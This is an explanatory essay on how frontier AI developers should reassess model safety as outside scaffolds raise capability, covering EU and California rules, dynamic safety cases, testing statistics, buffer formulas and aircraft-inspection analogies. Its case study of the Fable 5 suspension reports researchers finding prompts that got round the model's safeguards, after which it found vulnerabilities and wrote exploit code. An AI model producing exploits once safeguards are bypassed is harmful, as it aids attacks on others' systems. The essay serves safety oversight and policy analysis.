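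### Whether an outside scaffold counts

The Code's main trigger for reassessment is in Measure 7.6. Before release, the developer gives the AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation "has been materially undermined". For the update, it must redo the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate.

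The Code gives five examples of such grounds, and an outside scaffold could fall under at least four of them:

- A condition that the developer listed before release has come about. The developer could have listed a large gain from a new scaffold.
- The model's capabilities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through additional tools or more computation per task. Affordances include the tools and computing power that a model can use.
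- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially. The Code defines use as including use by "other actors", which supports applying this example to outsiders.
- New developments have undermined the earlier tests or materially improved testing methods. A scaffold that draws much more from the model could do either.

The remaining example is a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. A scaffold would fall under this example once someone had used it to cause or nearly cause serious harm.

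On this reading, outside scaffolds clearly can trigger a reassessment. The chapter's introduction supports this, saying that assessments should consider other software into which people may integrate the model. But a new scaffold does not trigger a reassessment automatically. It has to materially undermine the developer's explanation, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. A scaffold that uses up 5 points of a 20-point buffer might reasonably not count, and one that uses up 18 probably should, but the Code sets no threshold between them.

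A developer can largely fix this problem itself by making its conditions specific. If its list includes "any public scaffold that raises the model's score by 10 points", the first example requires a reassessment as soon as it occurs. A vague condition, such as "unexpected progress in agents", would leave room for argument each time.

Developers also have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. This goes further than Anthropic's promise of regular Risk Reports, because the update requires a full assessment that meets current standards for elicitation. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than an accepted reference model. A developer would struggle to argue that nothing had changed after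 new tools appeared, even if the model's parameters were the same, because the Code lists access to tools among a model's affordances.

The six-month rule covers only each developer's most capable models, so only the general trigger requires developers to reassess older ones. This gap matters because Anthropic found attackers using its less capable models. The monitoring duty also ends when the developer stops making a model available, but copies of an open-weight model remain in use long after that.

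### Deadlines and enforcement in Europe

When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For other grounds, including outside scaffolds, the update should be complete under the Code within a "reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of them. Because the deadline depends on when the developer becomes aware, developers have a reason not to look very hard, although the monitoring duty partly counters this.

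The Code sets exact deadlines for reporting incidents that have already caused harm. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code sets no similar deadline for a scaffold that could make such an attack possible.

The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for preparing, running and analysing most tests, and developers have another five business days to send a finished update to the AI Office. Together that is about five weeks, not counting the time it took to discover the scaffold. If a developer accepted a model as safe because it was no more capable than a second model, and the second model turns out to be dangerous, the developer has six months to find a new comparison or complete the assessments it had skipped.

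The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, which are the models outsiders have had the longest time to build around.

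Effective enforcement also requires the regulator to notice what has changed. When the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, the chapter's drafters warned that the AI Office had nobody assigned to follow developments in frontier AI. They recommended a team for this and a safety unit of 100 people. Without such a team, the Commission would depend heavily on developers to report that their own arguments had failed.

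### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The clause quoted by METR requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess dangerous capability thresholds. Each developer decides what commitments to make in its framework.

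The framework must also describe what would lead the developer to update it, and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to require a new public report. Developers publish this report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A scaffold built by an outsider does not change the developer's model, so it would not normally count as a modified version. However, the law requires developers to review their frameworks every year and to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days.

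The European Code lists events that should lead to a reassessment, including some that outsiders cause, but lets the developer judge whether they are material. California has no comparable list. If a company wrote an exact trigger, the state could enforce it very effectively, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", which leaves the state little to enforce.

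### Dynamic safety cases

When a trigger fires, the developer must reassess the model but may not know which part of the safety argument has failed. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to link triggers to the parts of the argument they affect. In a safety case, a developer lays out its reasoning and evidence for believing that a product is safe enough for a particular use. In most industries, engineers write one before a product enters service and rarely revise it, partly because revision is slow manual work. The paper argues that this practice suits AI poorly because capabilities, uses and the understanding of risk keep changing.

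Cârlan and colleagues' system for keeping a safety case up to date borrows from self-driving cars. The developer breaks the safety argument into separate claims and attaches measurable indicators to them. Software monitors the indicators and checks for claims that no longer match the evidence. When an indicator passes its limit, the software flags the affected claim, and people decide whether to repair the argument or change how they deploy the model. The researchers demonstrate the method on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities.

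The following invented example applies the idea to an inability argument about hacking. Each limit is a trigger tied to one claim.

| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The exercises predict real attacks | Attacks in which the model did something it could not do in tests | One confirmed case |
| The tested scaffold is close to the best available | Gain from the best new scaffold on the probe tasks | 10 points |
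| Attackers can't afford many more attempts than the testers made | Cost of one attempt | Falls by half |
| Users have the same model that the developer tested | Change in the original scaffold's score | 5 points |

If a new scaffold adds 12 points, the claim about the tested scaffold no longer holds. The developer has to measure how much of the buffer remains but can keep its evidence that the exercises predict real attacks. If the indicator for real attacks passes its limit instead, a new score on the same exercises would be of little use, because the exercises may be misleading.

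This arrangement would also make the European trigger easier to apply, since developers could use the indicators as the conditions they list in their reports. The January 2027 report, for example, could then show which indicators had changed since July. The one-year allowance for scaffolding gains in Buhl and colleagues' example is already such a condition.

The method can't correct errors in the original argument, which Cârlan and colleagues stress must still be sound, particularly for the most severe risks. If the argument omits the claim that several companies' models are harmless in combination, no indicator would warn about a system like Land's. The limits must also be set carefully, because noisy measurements can trigger an alarm when nothing has changed.

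### False alarms and missed gains

The probe-task trigger described at the start can be used to calculate how often this would happen. Assume that a released model has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, and that a new scaffold does not change that chance. Each time, testers do fresh runs in both scaffolds, and the trigger fires if the model scores at least 10 points higher in the new one.

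Each score varies by chance, so the difference between them does too. Its standard error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{100}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{100}}\approx0.069,
$$

or 6.9 points. A 10-point rise is therefore only about 1.44 standard errors above zero. With the usual normal approximation, the probability of a false alarm is

$$
P(Z\ge1.44)\approx0.07,
$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A 7% risk may seem acceptable for one comparison. But a developer that tests five new scaffolds every quarter makes 20 comparisons a year. Using the unrounded probability of 7.45%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

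$$
1-(1-0.0745)^{20}\approx0.79.
$$

The developer would have a 79% chance of ordering at least one unnecessary re-evaluation in the year, or about 83% if the calculation allows for scores being whole numbers of tasks. After a few false alarms, staff might stop taking the trigger seriously.

Using more tasks makes false alarms much less likely. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls by half, to about 3.5 points, so a 10-point rise is almost 2.9 standard errors above zero. The risk of a false alarm drops to about 0.2% per comparison and 4% over 20 comparisons.

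The developer could get the same low rate with only 100 tasks by raising the firing level to 20 points. That would save money but miss many real gains. Suppose a new scaffold raises the chance of solving each task from 40% to 55%. The standard error is about 7 points, so the measured gain would reach the 20 points needed to fire the trigger only about 24% of the time.

| Design | False alarm in one comparison | At least one in 20 comparisons | Chance of missing a real 15-point gain |
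|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, fires at 10 points | 7% | 79% | 24% |
| 100 tasks, fires at 20 points | 0.2% | 4% | 76% |
| 400 tasks, fires at 10 points | 0.2% | 4% | 8% |
| 100 tasks at 5 points, then 400 new tasks at 10 points | 0.05% | 1% | 15% |

Adding tasks to a test can't make up for a trigger that is set too high. If the real gain is exactly 10 points and the trigger is set at a measured gain of 10 points, the measured gain will fall short about half the time, whether the test has 100 tasks or 10,000. A developer that needs to detect 10-point gains should therefore set the trigger lower, perhaps at 5 points, and use enough tasks to keep false alarms rare.

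The two-stage design in the last row is a reasonable compromise. Testers screen every scaffold on a smaller set of tasks and use the larger set only when the first result shows a gain of at least 5 points. If the scaffolds make no difference, about a quarter of comparisons go on to the second stage, so the design requires roughly half as much testing on average as running 400 tasks every time. However, it is more likely to miss a real gain, because a scaffold has to pass both stages.

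These figures assume that every task is equally hard. Real test sets contain some tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. Those tasks add little random variation, so false alarms would be rarer than in the table. Before choosing a firing level, testers can estimate the variation by running the original scaffold several times and comparing the results.

The developer also has to set the number of repeat tests in advance. If it can keep retesting until the measured gain falls below 10 points, it will eventually cancel many real alarms by chance. In the two-stage design, the second result should be final, and the full re-evaluation should begin if that result reaches the firing level.

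## How the re-testing interval and the speed of response determine the buffer

A re-evaluation protects people only if the developer acts on it before the model becomes dangerous. Outsiders keep improving their scaffolds while testers run the model, managers discuss the results and engineers put a restriction in place, so the buffer has to last until all of this is done. Testing more often and acting faster reduce the buffer needed, but not to zero.

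### A simple formula

The formula below is a simple model made up for this comparison. It isn't a rule that any regulator or company has adopted. It uses effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so gains add. The symbols are:

- $u$, the under-elicitation in each test;
- $g$, the rate at which new scaffolds add capability;
- $\tau$, the time from the start of one test to the start of the next;
- $d$, the time needed to finish a test and decide what to do;
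- $a$, the time needed to put the decision into effect.

In the worst case, a released model scores just low enough to pass. Its true capability is already higher than its score by $u$. Scaffolds then improve for a period $\tau$ before the next test starts, and go on improving during $d$ and $a$. If the model is to stay below the threshold throughout, the buffer $b$ must satisfy

$$
b \ge u+g(\tau+d+a).
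$$

A developer that never tests again has no occasion to respond, so its buffer must cover the whole period of use, $W$:

$$
b \ge u+gW .
$$

Re-testing therefore helps by replacing $W$ with a shorter period. It doesn't remove $u$, since each new test can miss something too. Even a developer that tested continuously would need to cover the growth during $d$ and $a$.

The formula rests on six assumptions:

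- The developer knows how much effective compute would take the model to the threshold.
- Scaffolds improve at a steady rate.
- Under-elicitation is no larger in later tests than in the first.
- Every re-evaluation uses scaffolds as good as those available to attackers, apart from the allowance for under-elicitation.
- The response removes the danger completely once it takes effect.
- The developer doesn't change the model between tests.

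Nobody knows where the threshold lies in effective compute, so the formula is more useful for comparing two testing arrangements than for choosing the size of a buffer.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose testers underestimate a model by a factor of 1.5, and new scaffolds double its capability every year. If the developer plans to offer the model for two years without testing it again, the buffer must be a factor of

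$$
1.5\times2^{2}=6 .
$$

Now suppose the developer tests every three months, takes one month to finish the test and decide, and takes another month to act. The buffer has to cover five months of growth instead of 24:

$$
1.5\times2^{5/12}\approx2.0 .
$$

With a buffer of 6, the developer can release a model only if it measures at or below a sixth of the threshold, while a buffer of 2 allows release at up to half. A model at 30% of the threshold would therefore pass only with the buffer of 2, which requires the developer to commit to the tests.

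The next table varies the interval and keeps the two months for deciding and acting.

| Time between tests | Growth the buffer must cover | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| No re-testing for two years | 24 months | 6.0 |
| 12 months | 14 months | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 8 months | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 5 months | 2.0 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 1.8 |
| Continuous testing | 2 months | 1.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few tests. Going from no tests to one a year cuts the buffer by almost half, while going from quarterly to monthly tests triples the work and only lowers the buffer from 2.0 to 1.8. The developer would do better to improve its elicitation. If it reduced under-elicitation from a factor of 1.5 to 1.25, quarterly testing would require a buffer of about 1.7, the same as the table shows for continuous testing.

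Shortening the response time by a month reduces the buffer as much as shortening the re-testing interval by a month. If managers could act on a result almost at once instead of taking a month, the buffer would fall to 1.9, the same as if the developer tested every two months instead of every three. Preparing a response in advance may well be cheaper than running 50% more tests.

Re-testing also protects against a wrong estimate of the growth rate, which matters because the observed gains on released models are too few to establish that rate. Suppose the developer expects capability to double each year, but it triples. Without re-testing, the developer needs a buffer of 13.5 but has only 6. With quarterly tests, it needs 2.4 but has 2.0. Both buffers are too small, but the shortfall with quarterly tests is much less serious, and the developer can correct its estimate after a test or two.

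### A sudden jump

The assumption of steady growth fails when somebody releases a scaffold that doubles a model's capability overnight. Suppose a model measures half the threshold, the most that quarterly testing allows, and its true capability is 75% of the threshold after accounting for under-elicitation. If the scaffold appears the day after a test, the model's capability jumps to 150% of the threshold, and the developer will need almost five months to run the next scheduled test and finish acting on it. If the scaffold appears at a random time between tests, people are exposed to a model above the threshold for three and a half months on average.

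A trigger can shorten this exposure. Suppose a monitor notices the scaffold within two weeks and the developer starts a re-evaluation immediately. With a month to decide and a month to act, the exposure lasts about two and a half months, half the worst case, but the model is over the threshold the whole time. To prevent any exposure from the doubling, the developer would need to double the buffer, to 4 with quarterly tests or 12 without re-testing. A fivefold jump would exceed even the larger quarterly buffer.

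The developer could reduce the exposure further by imposing a temporary restriction as soon as the trigger fires and lifting it if the re-evaluation finds no problem. Exposure would then last little longer than the two weeks it took to notice the scaffold. But false alarms would also interrupt the service, and customers won't tolerate many of them. Temporary restrictions work best if they are mild, such as a lower limit on requests from new accounts.

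A private scaffold that monitors never see won't set off the trigger, and the next scheduled test will also miss the capability gain unless the testers have built an equally good scaffold. Such a scaffold makes $u$ in the formula larger than the developer thinks.

### How aircraft inspectors set their intervals

Aircraft engineers face a similar problem with metal fatigue. Repeated loads cause small cracks, which can grow for many flights before they endanger the aircraft. Under an approach called damage tolerance, engineers accept that cracks may appear and schedule inspections to find them in time. The FAA's *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2011), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how to set the interval:

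1. Engineers determine the detectable size, which is the smallest crack that an average inspector can find reliably.
2. They determine the critical size, at which the structure has only the minimum strength that the rules require.
3. They estimate how long a crack takes to grow from the detectable to the critical size, usually by calculation.
4. They divide that time by at least 2 to get the interval between inspections.

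For example, if a crack takes 10,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical, inspectors must check at least every 5,000 flights to have at least two chances to find it.

For an AI model, the warning level plays the part of the detectable crack and the capability threshold that of the critical one. In the worked example with a buffer of 2, a model that has just reached the warning level takes five months to reach the threshold. Quarterly tests with a two-month response use up all five, so the developer has only one chance. To survive one failed test, it would have to cover a second interval:

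$$
b \ge u+g(2\tau+d+a), \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.5\times2^{8/12}\approx2.4 .
$$

Re-testing is less useful than it seems if testers use the same weak scaffold both times, because they will probably miss the same capabilities again.

If cracks grow too fast for practical inspections, the FAA advises replacing or modifying the part at a fixed time, whatever its condition. Re-testing has a similar limit. With a buffer of only 1.6, the model in the example would go from the warning level to the threshold in just over a month. The developer needs two months to decide and act, so no testing schedule would give it enough time. The developer would have to respond faster or keep a larger buffer.

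The FAA doesn't fully trust inspections even where they are possible, because experience shows that they never find every crack. Once inspectors start finding cracks in a type of aircraft, the FAA may require more frequent inspections or order the part replaced across the fleet. For airliners, the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) adds a "limit of validity", a total number of flights or hours beyond which no aircraft of that type may fly unless new evidence supports an extension. A company that hosts an AI model could similarly set a date on which it will withdraw the model unless it has renewed the safety argument.

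Aircraft engineers have three advantages over AI testers. First, they can put a test airframe through far more simulated flights than any aircraft in service has made. Until that test is complete, the FAA limits aircraft in service to half the flight cycles that the test airframe has completed. AI testers have no similar way to find out in advance how much a model's capabilities will grow after release. Second, an aircraft is on the ground during an inspection, whereas customers usually go on using a model while testers re-evaluate it. Third, cracks reach a critical size in one aircraft at a time, but a published scaffold can improve every copy of a model on the same day.

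The comparison supports the general method of deriving an inspection interval from a growth rate and a detection limit. The result warrants less confidence for AI models, because engineers have measured how cracks grow much more thoroughly than anyone has measured how scaffolds improve.

### Responses for hosted models

A company that hosts its own model can do several things when a re-evaluation goes badly. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, catalogue the options and draw on the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. Most of them fit into four groups:

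| Response | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | Filters that block malware or dangerous genetic sequences | Attackers may get around them, and they also block some harmless work |
| Limited tools and features | Less text per request, no web browsing, no fine-tuning | A scaffold may supply the missing function itself |
| Restricted access | Bans, hourly limits on requests, a list of approved customers | Attackers may open new accounts or pose as approved customers |
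| Withdrawal | Taking the model off the market | Every customer loses it |

The best restriction depends on how the new scaffold works. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and people soon use them to run a political destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services. This works because the agents depended on making many requests. Reducing the amount of text the model can take in would be less effective against a scaffold that stores its own notes and feeds them back a little at a time.

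Measures short of withdrawal also leave some of the danger in place, whereas the formula assumes that the response removes it. A list of approved customers lets fewer people use the model but leaves it as capable as before. Refusing new customers, as Anthropic's 2023 policy provided, doesn't stop an attacker who already has an account. No measure can take back instructions that a model has already given someone, which is why O'Brien and colleagues want filters for the most dangerous outputs to work automatically.

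Much of the time between a bad result and an effective response is spent deciding who may act and what to tell customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend settling this beforehand. A developer should agree on thresholds for action, state who has the authority to act, and write into its contracts that it may restrict the model. It should also help customers with safety-critical uses prepare a fallback, such as an older model or human operators. Authority can be shared, as at Toyota, where any production-line worker could stop the line by pulling a cord.

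Companies have withdrawn models quickly when hardly anyone depended on them yet. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that customers have built into many products. In that case $a$ grows as a model gets older, and outsiders have also had longer to build scaffolds around it. A developer that measures its response time in a drill during the first week after release would then underestimate how long a response would take in the second year.

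### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how fast a company can withdraw a model when forced to. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. The newsletter article *Grounded* reports that requests to both models were returning errors by 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later. The article gets the weekday of the order wrong, so the exact minute may not be reliable either.

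Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the suspension began with a report by Amazon researchers, not with a re-test or a new scaffold. The researchers had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code to exploit one. After learning of the report, the government used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

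We can learn about $a$ from this case, but very little about $\tau$ or $d$. A company can withdraw a hosted model within hours of an order. A voluntary withdrawal would probably take longer, because managers would first have to agree that the evidence justified it. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on it.

Repairing the safeguards took longer than withdrawing the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced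 AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also puts the suspension at about three weeks.

A developer can therefore count $a$ as the time until its first effective measure, even if the permanent repair takes weeks. In the worked example, a withdrawal within hours instead of a month would cut the buffer only from 2.0 to 1.9, because the other four months of growth would remain. A fast response would help more after a sudden jump, when the model is above the threshold throughout the delay.

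The suspension's safety benefit is less clear. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it names the models, so others could repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost little, because all of its other models stayed available.

The company also says it deliberately set the original classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A technique that only partly bypasses them therefore lets harmless requests through before dangerous ones. Like a buffer around the model's capability, this buffer around the safeguards gives the developer time to respond.

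After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. The draft scale rates each technique by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the worst cases, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The same four criteria would also suit a new scaffold. A developer that had decided in advance how to respond to each rating could shorten $d$ considerably.

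### Why open-weight models are different

If Anthropic had published the parameters of Fable 5, the order of 12 June could not have withdrawn the model. Everyone who had downloaded it could have kept using it, and the new classifier would have protected only copies run by operators who chose to install it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly published models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for such models. Cloud companies can still stop offering an openly published model, but they can't stop people from running it on their own machines.

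In the formula, $a$ then has no upper limit. A developer that tests every month instead of every year learns sooner that the model has become dangerous, but people can still use it for just as long. The buffer has to cover the whole period of use, as if nobody ever tested again. In the worked example, that means a factor of 6 for two years of use and 48 for five.

Growth presumably can't continue at the same rate forever, because the model's fixed parameters limit what any scaffold can get out of it. But nobody knows where that limit is. The allowance for under-elicitation also has to cover any fine-tuning that attackers could do but the testers didn't.

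When engineers can't easily protect an aircraft part through inspection, as with landing gear, they test how long it lasts and replace it well before then. For well-understood parts, the FAA suggests starting with a safety factor of 3, so a part that lasted 30,000 landings in a test would be replaced after about 10,000. Open-weight models are also hard to protect through inspection, and they pose a harder problem because nobody can replace them at the end of their safe life.

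Two things could make the necessary buffer smaller. First, an old model adds little danger once attackers can get a better one, so its effective period of use may end before people stop running it. This is not very comforting, since it requires somebody else to have released something at least as dangerous. Second, defences can improve. If software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, the model needs more capability to do serious harm, so the threshold rises.

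Re-testing is still useful here because it can tell defenders what to prepare for. In another of the hypothetical cases in *Deployment corrections*, somebody leaks the parameters of one company's model, and attackers use it to find ways past the filters on a stronger model that another company hosts. The second company has to withdraw its model, then uses a copy of the leaked one to train better filters. If the company had tested the leaked model in current scaffolds as soon as it appeared, it might have found the weakness first. The case also shows that an open-weight model can use up part of another model's buffer.

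Defenders need time to respond as well. A warning that a model can exploit a certain type of flaw helps only if software companies can fix the flaw, and their customers install the fix, before attackers use the flaw. For some dangers, such as biological weapons, new defences could take years. A developer shouldn't count on them to make up for a small buffer unless it has good reason to think they will arrive in time.

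Re-tests of an open-weight model can also improve decisions about its successors. If the re-tests show that capability is growing faster than expected, the developer can require a larger buffer for the next model or offer it only as a hosted service.

The developer can collect some of this evidence by hosting the model before publishing its parameters. Suppose a model measures a twelfth of the threshold at its hosted release. If it measures a sixth after a year in which outsiders have built scaffolds for it, its capability has doubled as expected and is still below the threshold by the factor of 6 needed for another two years. If it measures a third, its capability has quadrupled, and the developer can keep the model on its own servers, an option it would have lost by publishing the parameters at the start.
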